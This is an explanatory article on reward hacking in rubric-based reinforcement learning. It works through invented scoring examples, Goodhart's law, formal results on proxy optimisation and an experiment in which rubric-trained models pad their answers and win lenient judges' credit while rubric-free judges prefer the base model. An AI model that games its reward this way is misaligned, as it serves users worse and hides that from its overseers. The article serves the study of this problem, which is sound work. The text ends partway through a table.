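# Goodhart failures when a model is optimised against a judge's rubric instead of user satisfaction

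## Rubrics, judges and user satisfaction

Developers train many language models using a second model, the judge, which scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are usually weighted. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. The rubric is a proxy for what users want, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose someone with a headache asks whether to take ibuprofen with food, and the rubric has twelve equally weighted items, including stomach irritation, ulcers, the maximum daily dose, kidney disease, blood thinners, pregnancy and advice to see a doctor. A three-sentence answer that recommends taking it with food or milk, stopping if the user's stomach hurts, and asking a pharmacist about other medicines meets perhaps four of the items. A five-hundred-word answer meets eleven and scores nearly three times as high, even though the user wanted the short one, because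 the training process doesn't ask users which answer they prefer.

### From reward models to rubrics

A judge is an ordinary language model with instructions to evaluate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the judge the question, the answer and all the criteria. For each criterion, the judge returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer meets every part, unless the wording presents the parts as examples ("such as", "including").

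Developers don't need a rubric or a judge when a program can check the answer by running the code or comparing the final number with the right one, because they can use the result directly as the reward. A program can't check answers to questions like "should I worry about this rash?" this way.

The older way around the problem was to collect human preferences. Raters chose between pairs of answers, and developers trained a network, called a reward model, to predict those choices and used its predictions as the reward. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists the drawbacks: the method needs a great many comparisons, the standard is implicit in the data, so nobody can edit it, and the reward model learns incidental features of the data such as length and formatting. Training can also lead to over-optimisation, where the predicted score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or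 get worse. The usual remedy is to gather fresh human feedback during training, which *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes as costly and slow.

A rubric puts the standard in writing, so people can read and dispute it. Developers use rubrics mainly for questions without an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also covers work that uses rubrics alongside an answer key to grade the reasoning, which a right-or-wrong check ignores.

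Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned this into a full training method. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each from a reference answer. The rubrics average seven or eight items, sorted into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. This beat training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also did better than the more transparent method of scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

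The GPQA gain is hard to attribute to gaming the judge, since those questions have answer keys. The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence about user satisfaction, because HealthBench is itself a collection of rubrics and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing.

The instructions for writing medical rubrics let the model writing the rubric add an item on conciseness if it matters, but the template classes that item as Optional. Optional items carry 1 or 2 points, against 5 for an essential fact. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for every question, with equal weight on correctness, completeness, conciseness and meeting the user's practical needs. The last two criteria concern how the answer serves its reader. The fixed list did worse than the question-specific rubrics. They argue that generic criteria miss what a particular question calls for, which is plausible.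 But HealthBench also scores answers against a checklist, so an answer that left out listed items to stay short would lose marks whatever its reader thought of it.

### Scoring an answer by hand

Mahmoud and colleagues write the reward in a form that allows for negative weights. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Then

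$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer's score is the summed weight of the desirable properties it has and the undesirable properties it lacks, divided by the total weight of all the properties, so it falls between 0 and 1.

One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues reproduce in full, for example, is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but about 150 mEq is prudent because correcting everything at once is risky.

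In an invented example, a short reply reads: "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The full deficit works out at 780 mEq, but correcting it all quickly is risky, so start with part of it." A longer reply sets out the formula and arithmetic, repeats and interprets the patient's readings, explains why the first correction should be partial, warns about overcorrection, and then recommends 400 mEq.

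| Criterion (abridged) | Weight | Short, right dose | Long, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the arithmetic | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Works in the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | 1 | 1 |
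| **Total out of 23** | | **10** | **18** |

The short reply scores 0.43, and the long one scores 0.78 even though it gets the dose wrong. For their own weighted-sum runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the point values with fixed ones (1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional, 0.9 for Pitfall), which would give these replies 0.49 and 0.81. Under the rubric-writing instructions, an answer that lacks an essential item is invalid, but a weighted sum cannot enforce this. The two replies are contrived, and a model that writes everything out will often get the dose right too and score 1.0. Even then, three of the points it gains over the short reply are for repeating numbers that the questioner had just supplied.

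The arithmetic gives this result because of the kind of criteria on the list. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example "Lists at least three symptoms of X." An answer meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as an error, padding or an irrelevant passage. Their examples include bans on medically incorrect statements and made-up eligibility rules.

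Every item in the bicarbonate rubric is presence-based, including the one with the negative weight. That item penalises an answer for *not mentioning* a risk, so an answer can avoid the penalty only by saying more. Other medical rubrics can have the same feature, because their template has each Pitfall begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The sign of a weight is therefore a poor guide to whether a criterion restrains an answer or lengthens it. Under the bicarbonate rubric, an extra paragraph on a side issue can gain marks and, as long as it leaves the listed items intact, cannot lose any, even if everything in it is false.

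Adding more rubric items about what to avoid may not help much. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can hardly list all the ways an answer might mislead or wander off the point. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the Pitfall items from training left the score on a 1,000-question portion of HealthBench unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics is bad at anticipating mistakes, so its Pitfall items seldom catch a real one.

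### How training uses the score

Both teams feed the scores into an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model in training, known as the policy, writes sixteen answers to the same question. The judge's marks give each answer a score, which GRPO compares with the group's average. It then adjusts the policy to make answers like the above-average ones more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely. The process repeats with other questions, for 300 steps in the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.

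If the average for the bicarbonate question were 0.6, the update would push the policy away from the short correct reply and towards the long incorrect one.

A criterion that all sixteen answers meet adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. Once the policy reliably recommends 150 mEq, the five points for the dose no longer affect training on that question. The scores then differ only because of the displayed arithmetic, the restated blood values and the remark about the base deficit. So these extras can influence training most when the answers already contain what the questioner asked for, and giving an item a small weight does not prevent this if the other items have cancelled out.

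### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem before language models existed. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate an equation for how much money people in Britain hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts that the equation broke down within a couple of years. Banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Each time they did, the broad money measure that the Bank was watching grew, although nobody had bought or built anything. The narrower measure of money stayed predictable. Critics blamed lax policy for the breakdown, but Goodhart thought the change in how banks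 competed was a large part of the explanation.

Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned that observation into what he later called a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

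Goodhart's remark was empirical, and others have since formalised it. It closely fits a rubric score, which is a measurable proxy for user satisfaction. Among answers written without the rubric in mind, a higher score may well go with a better answer. Training then optimises for the score, and a boilerplate disclaimer can raise it without improving the answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to represent. The term does not imply intention on the model's part.

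### Rubric, judge and user

The phrase "the model games the rubric" is imprecise because it doesn't distinguish between what the rubric lists, what the judge credits and what the user values. These can diverge in different ways, which require different remedies.

One failure occurs when the judge misapplies the rubric. The short bicarbonate reply gives the figure of 780 mEq but never states the formula. A lenient judge might treat the formula as implied and award the five points anyway, which raises the score from 0.43 to 0.65 for the same answer. A policy can learn to produce text that earns such undeserved credit. To detect this, Mahmoud and colleagues separate the training judge, whose marks are the reward, from stronger reference judges, which mark the same answers against the same rubric but play no part in training. Where the reference judges withhold a point that the training judge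 gave, the training judge is probably at fault, and a better one should help.

If a rubric omits what the user values, the rubric has to be rewritten, because a better judge won't help. The long reply with the wrong dose gets its score of 0.78 from a judge that makes no mistakes. Detecting this problem requires a rubric-free judgement, which is an assessment of the answer's quality by a person or model that has not seen the training rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues use language models for this judgement too, so their comparison can show that a rubric disagrees with a general sense of quality, but not whether users would agree with the models.

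The judge can also bring in preferences that come from neither the rubric nor the user. It has more room to do so when it gives one overall rating, as in the most successful version of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The obvious candidate is length bias, a preference for the longer of two answers beyond what the added content is worth. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics brought judges of every size closer to human preferences. But their test pairs set a clinician-approved answer against a deliberately spoiled copy, and the instructions for spoiling it suggest removing information, cutting disclaimers, blurring specifics and muddling the order. They don't suggest padding, so a judge could do very well on these pairs and still favour long answers.

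User satisfaction means how well an answer served the person who asked, in that person's own view. Ratings, clicks and return visits measure it only partly. It is also a flawed target, because a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer. A tired junior doctor might be glad of the two-sentence reply about bicarbonate, and would have been just as glad if the number in it were wrong. The bicarbonate rubric includes the formula and the worked arithmetic because they let a reader check the dose.

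## The theory of proxy measures under optimisation

Goodhart described a pattern without explaining why it occurs. Researchers have since offered several explanations, which differ over how much damage a flawed proxy can do and whether optimising it harder must eventually make things worse.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Answer length can illustrate all four, because longer answers are often more useful.

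Suppose a developer collects many answers to one question and keeps the longest. It is probably more useful than average, since useful content takes up space, but it is probably also wordier than average, since wordiness takes up space too. This is *regressional* Goodhart: the proxy is the goal plus noise, and selecting for the proxy selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall. If the goal $G$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, each extra unit of the proxy brings on average

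$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

units of the goal. If usefulness and wordiness vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the easiest to allow for, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because a statistician can discount the score accordingly. And it can't make answers worse by itself, since under this formula usefulness keeps rising with the proxy, just more slowly than the proxy suggests.

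*Extremal* Goodhart can make answers worse. Suppose the answers that people compared ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were nearly always better. A reward model trained on those comparisons may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained against it may then write 1,500 words, a length at which nobody checked the pattern. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, caused by an oversimplified rule, from one caused by a real change in the relationship past some point. For example, if answers over a certain length hit the output limit and break off mid-sentence, even a rule that was exactly right for shorter answers fails. These failures are harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range shows no sign of them.

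In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the correlation breaks when someone changes the proxy directly. Knowing a lot about a subject makes an answer both longer and better. Repeating the question also makes an answer longer, but it adds no knowledge and so doesn't make the answer better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a company knows that the judge behind a public ranking favours long answers, it can train its model to write long answers and climb the ranking without serving users any better. Gao and colleagues apply the term to a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to do this. That assessment does not apply to the much more capable models of 2026.

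The mechanisms often occur together. A policy trained on a rubric that lists facts can show causal Goodhart effects when it adds boilerplate that meets a criterion, and extremal ones when it includes more facts than the rubric's writer expected in any answer. Noise in the judge's scores adds some regressional Goodhart effects. The classification doesn't predict how large any of these effects will be, or what happens to a quality the rubric omits.

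### What happens to qualities the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study that last question with a mathematical model. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The main assumptions are:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ marks which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ rises with every attribute, so once the limit binds, more of one thing means less of another.
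- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it names.
- The machine improves the proxy step by step and eventually gets as close to its maximum as the constraint allows.

They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. This can happen without any hostility towards the unnamed attribute, because the machine can use the resources elsewhere.

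Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an attribute can fall to its minimum without disastrous results, so they prove the stronger result that optimisation can push utility below any chosen level. This requires that at least one attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum and that, loosely speaking, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They show that this second condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the general result. The typical case is diminishing returns, where each further gain in an attribute the proxy includes matters less to the person, while the sacrifices needed to achieve it matter at least as much as before.

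Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, optimising it fully sets those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, which reduces utility to about 14.1. In the simulated run, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, because the system started with plenty of diversity and well-being.

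A rubric that lists facts and omits brevity fits the central part of this model. The reader's attention is the limited resource, the listed facts are the named attributes, and the attention the answer leaves unused is an unnamed attribute. A policy optimised against this rubric will add a paragraph whenever doing so satisfies another criterion.

Other assumptions fit less well, mostly in ways that limit the damage. In the theoretical model, the proxy always rewards a little more of a named attribute, whereas a rubric criterion is either met or not and the total score cannot exceed 1. Once an answer meets every criterion, adding more does not raise the score, so an answer to a twenty-item rubric will be about as long as twenty items require. A judge biased towards long answers would restore some of the pressure to add more. The harm from long answers is also limited, because software caps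 their length and readers can skim or give up. The theorem about unlimited harm therefore doesn't carry over, although a smaller loss is still possible. Early in training there may be no trade-off, because a policy that starts with rambling answers can replace filler with facts and improve both its rubric score and its brevity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to hold the unnamed attributes fixed while the machine improves the named ones, which is hard without a full list of the unnamed ones. The second is to keep changing the proxy. If the machine wastes no resources, and the person keeps choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, each short stretch of optimisation raises utility. For a rubric, this would mean revising the criteria during training, such as by adding brevity once answers have become long enough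 for it to matter. Without the assumption about waste, the person's best guarantee comes from switching the machine off immediately.

### Twenty items

A small invented example shows the size of the effect when the resource is a reader's patience. An answer can contain up to twenty items, with the most useful added first. Item $k$ is worth $1/k$ to the user, so the first is worth 1, the second 0.5 and the twentieth 0.05. Every item costs the user 0.22 to read. User satisfaction with an answer of $n$ items is

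$$S(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k} - 0.22\,n.$$

The rubric weights all twenty items equally, so the score is $n/20$.

| Items | Rubric score | Value of content | Reading cost | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.08 | 0.88 | **1.20** |
| 5 | 25% | 2.28 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.93 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 75% | 3.32 | 3.30 | 0.02 |
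| 20 | 100% | 3.60 | 4.40 | −0.80 |

The fourth item is worth 0.25, slightly more than the effort of reading it, and the fifth is worth 0.20, slightly less. Satisfaction therefore peaks at four items, where the rubric score is only 20%. At fifteen items the user is barely better off than with no answer, and at twenty, where the rubric score is perfect, the user is clearly worse off. This happens even though everything in the answer is true and relevant and the judge makes no mistakes.

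The obvious fix for length, a flat penalty on each item, cannot make a four-item answer score higher than all others, because the rubric gives every item the same weight. Each item adds 0.05 to the rubric score, so with a penalty of $c$ per item, an answer with $n$ items earns $n(0.05 - c)$. If $c$ is below 0.05, the highest-scoring answer has all twenty items. If $c$ is above 0.05, it has none. If $c$ is exactly 0.05, every answer scores zero.

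A penalty that grows with each additional item could limit the answer to four items, but the rubric would then give any four the same score. An answer made of items 17 to 20 would score 20%, the same as one made of items 1 to 4, and its satisfaction would be −0.66.

Now suppose the weights follow usefulness, with item $k$ weighted in proportion to $1/k$. If the weights add up to 1, the first five are 0.278, 0.139, 0.093, 0.069 and 0.056. On the same scale, the reading cost is 0.061 per item. The fourth item's weight is above this cost and the fifth's is below it, so the highest-scoring answer has exactly the four items the user wants. Both changes are necessary. With these weights but no reading cost, the policy would still include all twenty items.

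This version is also less sensitive to errors in the penalty. If the developer sets the penalty at half the right level, the policy includes nine items and satisfaction is 0.85. At double the right level, the policy includes two and satisfaction is 1.06. Under equal weights, a small error near the threshold switches the policy from including every item to including none. Real rubrics fall between the two cases because developers usually give items a few different weights, so a flat penalty would remove all the items of a given weight at once.

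### Rewarding only what one can measure

The matching penalty assumes that the developer knows how much of a burden reading is for the user. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what an employer should do when part of a job is hard to measure. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the personal burden depends on total effort, so effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome. The worker puts extra effort where it is best rewarded. If the employer can measure only one task and pays by results, the worker neglects the other.

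Holmstrom and Milgrom start with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be best. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should offer no bonus for the measured one, even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk. The result also requires that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

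In less extreme cases some bonus makes sense. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of a little more of the measured and the unmeasured work, and let $m$ be how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. The best bonus is then proportional to

$$B_1 - m\,B_2,$$

with a further reduction for risk and measurement error. If the measured work displaces enough of something valuable, the bonus should fall to zero or even become a penalty. If the two kinds of work help each other, $m$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify.

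The comparison is loose because a policy doesn't tire or draw a wage, but the base model does resemble a worker on a fixed salary in that it already writes passable answers before any rubric training. The formula then suggests that the reward for completeness should depend on what completeness displaces. A strong reward does no harm when an extra fact makes an answer easier to act on, but the reward should be lower than the value of the fact taken alone when the fact makes the recommendation harder to find. The formula gives no reason to expect the same weights to be right for every question.

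Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that employers use rules instead of incentives when performance is hard to assess, such as banning outside business during working hours. A hard limit on answer length would be a similar rule. It would limit how much brevity the model could sacrifice, and nobody would have to measure the value of brevity. As with the growing penalty, though, the rubric's weights would still determine which items the answer covers.

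### When a proxy cannot be hacked

It would be convenient if a developer could find an incomplete rubric that was safe to optimise however hard the training pushed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely one exists. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

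where $J$ is the average reward a policy earns. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone. The equal weights in the twenty-item example fail in the same way even if reading takes no time or effort, because items 10 and 11 together score twice as much as item 1 but are worth less than a fifth as much to the user.

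The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model gives each possible answer a probability, which makes the requirement much harder to meet. Suppose a question has a bad, a decent and a good answer, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the user, and the rubric scores them 0, 0.8 and 1. The rubric ranks all three correctly. However, a policy that always gives the decent answer averages 0.8 on the rubric and 0.5 for the user, while one that gives the good answer 65% of the time and the bad one otherwise averages 0.65 on both.

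| Policy | Average rubric score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always the decent answer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Good answer 65% of the time, otherwise bad | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Moving from the mixed policy to the steady one raises the score and makes users worse off on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the true reward distinguishes between policies at all, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when only policies that already score well, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, but training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't limited to a finite set.

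A hackable proxy is one that *could* mislead, but Skalse and colleagues say that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. They concede that their definition may be too strict, partly because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and proposes an alternative. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the alternative starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the base model. Hacking occurs when the policy with the best proxy score has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

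Under the looser definition, hacking occurs only if users end up worse off than before training. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it can miss large losses in satisfaction. If the effort of reading each item subtracted 0.10 from satisfaction instead of 0.22, satisfaction would peak at about 1.93 with nine or ten items and drop to 1.60 at twenty. A base model that included two items would start at 1.30. Full optimisation would still leave users better off than before, so it wouldn't count as hacking, even though about half of the improvement had been lost.

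### The over-optimisation curve

These results are theoretical. The classic empirical measurement comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used models of the GPT-3 generation. Detecting a proxy's failure requires a better measure to compare it with, and collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the proxies and evaluated the results with the gold model.

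They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability $\pi(y)$ that the new policy gives each answer with the starting probability $\pi_0(y)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy favours answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

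$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when they simply generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

when they trained the policy by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score climbs, reaches a peak and falls, while the proxy score carries on upwards. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of the decline. For the best-of-$n$ method, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at 4 nats, which is about what one gets from picking the best of 150 answers.

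Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparison data also helped. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone can't produce a peak. They mention in a footnote that, in other experiments, optimised policies had produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

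Later work supports the general shape, with qualifications. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Here there is a theory behind it. A policy that moves by $K$ nats can raise its average reward only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers, so there is a limit to how good an answer they can identify. On this account the sensible amount of drift grows with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and raises the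 achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated 30,400 cases from small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it does not estimate the risk for language models. In their geometric explanation, the possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners. Optimisation moves in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, then continues along it. If the proxy and the true reward point in similar enough directions, both keep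 rising. If the angle between them exceeds a critical value, the next stretch raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

None of these experiments used a rubric. Aouad and colleagues trace the proxy's errors to a shortage of comparisons. More data can fix that, but it can't add a missing criterion, such as brevity, to a rubric. Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. That gap is the main worry with rubrics, and later experiments that trained models with rubrics also measured a divergence.

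### What a penalty for drift can prevent

Goodhart failures grow as the model moves away from the base model, so developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true utility plus an error, and shows that whether this penalty protects the true goal depends on how often the error is extremely large.

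If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger, the penalty on divergence from the base model can fail completely. Suppose a few answers have extremely high rewards by mistake. A policy can behave like the base model nearly all the time but produce one of those answers slightly more often. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero, and users gain nothing. If instead the error has a light tail and is independent of utility, relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful.

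Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

For rubrics the catastrophic case is impossible, because the score can't exceed 1. A policy that produces a perfect-scoring answer 1% more often raises its average score by at most 0.01. But the penalty may still be insufficient, because the reassuring result assumes that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear to have light tails. In the twenty-item example, the error clearly depends on quality, since the answers the rubric overrates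 most are the ones that tire the reader.

For example, a base model might give the four-item answer 60% of the time, the ten-item answer 35% and the twenty-item answer 5%. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per nat, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Penalty per nat | Share of twenty-item answers | Average score | Average satisfaction |
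|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 34.5% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 9% | 39.5% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 74.2% | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | −0.80 |

A heavy penalty limits the loss by keeping the policy close to the base model, but it never turns the loss into a gain, because it penalises change of any kind and the rubric still determines which changes are rewarded. The exception is a base model that usually left out useful items, which would improve at first. Always giving the twenty-item answer moves this policy only 3 nats from the base model, which already gave that answer one time in twenty. Language models often pad their answers, so a policy that pads more incurs only a small drift penalty.

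Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. At a given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty scored no higher on the gold measure than policies trained without one. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Where the turning point lies

Stopping early helps only if researchers know when to stop, and they can't work that out from theory alone. The peak in the Gao formulas depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which researchers can estimate only by measuring the true goal during training. This is easy with a gold model, but measuring user satisfaction would require asking users about answers from several checkpoints. A known peak also doesn't transfer well from one method to another, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to reach the same gold score.

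The twenty-item example depends just as heavily on the reading penalty, whose value nobody knows. At a penalty of 0.22, the best answer has four items. At 0.10, it has nine or ten, and below 0.05 there is no turning point, because even the last item is worth reading. The penalty surely differs between a worried parent on a phone and a pharmacist at a desk, even if they ask the same question.

The initial rise isn't certain either. It occurs in the example because the useful items come first, and an equal-weight rubric doesn't ensure that order. If the policy added items in random order, each would add 0.18 to satisfaction on average and subtract 0.22, so satisfaction would tend to fall from the first item onwards. A real policy probably starts with the more useful facts, since it learned to write from people who do. Finding out how soon it runs out of them would take an experiment, because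 the score rises by the same five points for every item, useful or not.

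## Training experiments with rubrics that reward completeness

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a rubric leaves out part of what makes an answer good. They trained a model against rubrics, then had strong judges compare its answers with the base model's, both with and without the rubric.

### The experiment

Each of the four training runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used either medical or science questions, with either a weak or a strong training judge. The training sets held 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged about 26 criteria.

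The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of them on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. All four runs made five passes through the questions, limited answers to 2,000 tokens and applied a small KL penalty.

With the weak judge, much of the rise in score came from credit that the reference judges did not give. The strong judge made far fewer of these grading mistakes, so its medical run is the better test of the rubrics themselves.

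### Judging with and without the rubric

For that run, the reference judges compared the final checkpoint with the base model on 500 questions. They preferred the final checkpoint on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues don't state how these percentages treat ties. Their detailed counts exclude every question on which either comparison ended in a tie, and show a slightly larger reversal.

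| Rule for choosing a winner | Questions counted | With rubric: trained model preferred | Without rubric: base model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures, tie rule not stated | – | 85.8% | 78.4% |
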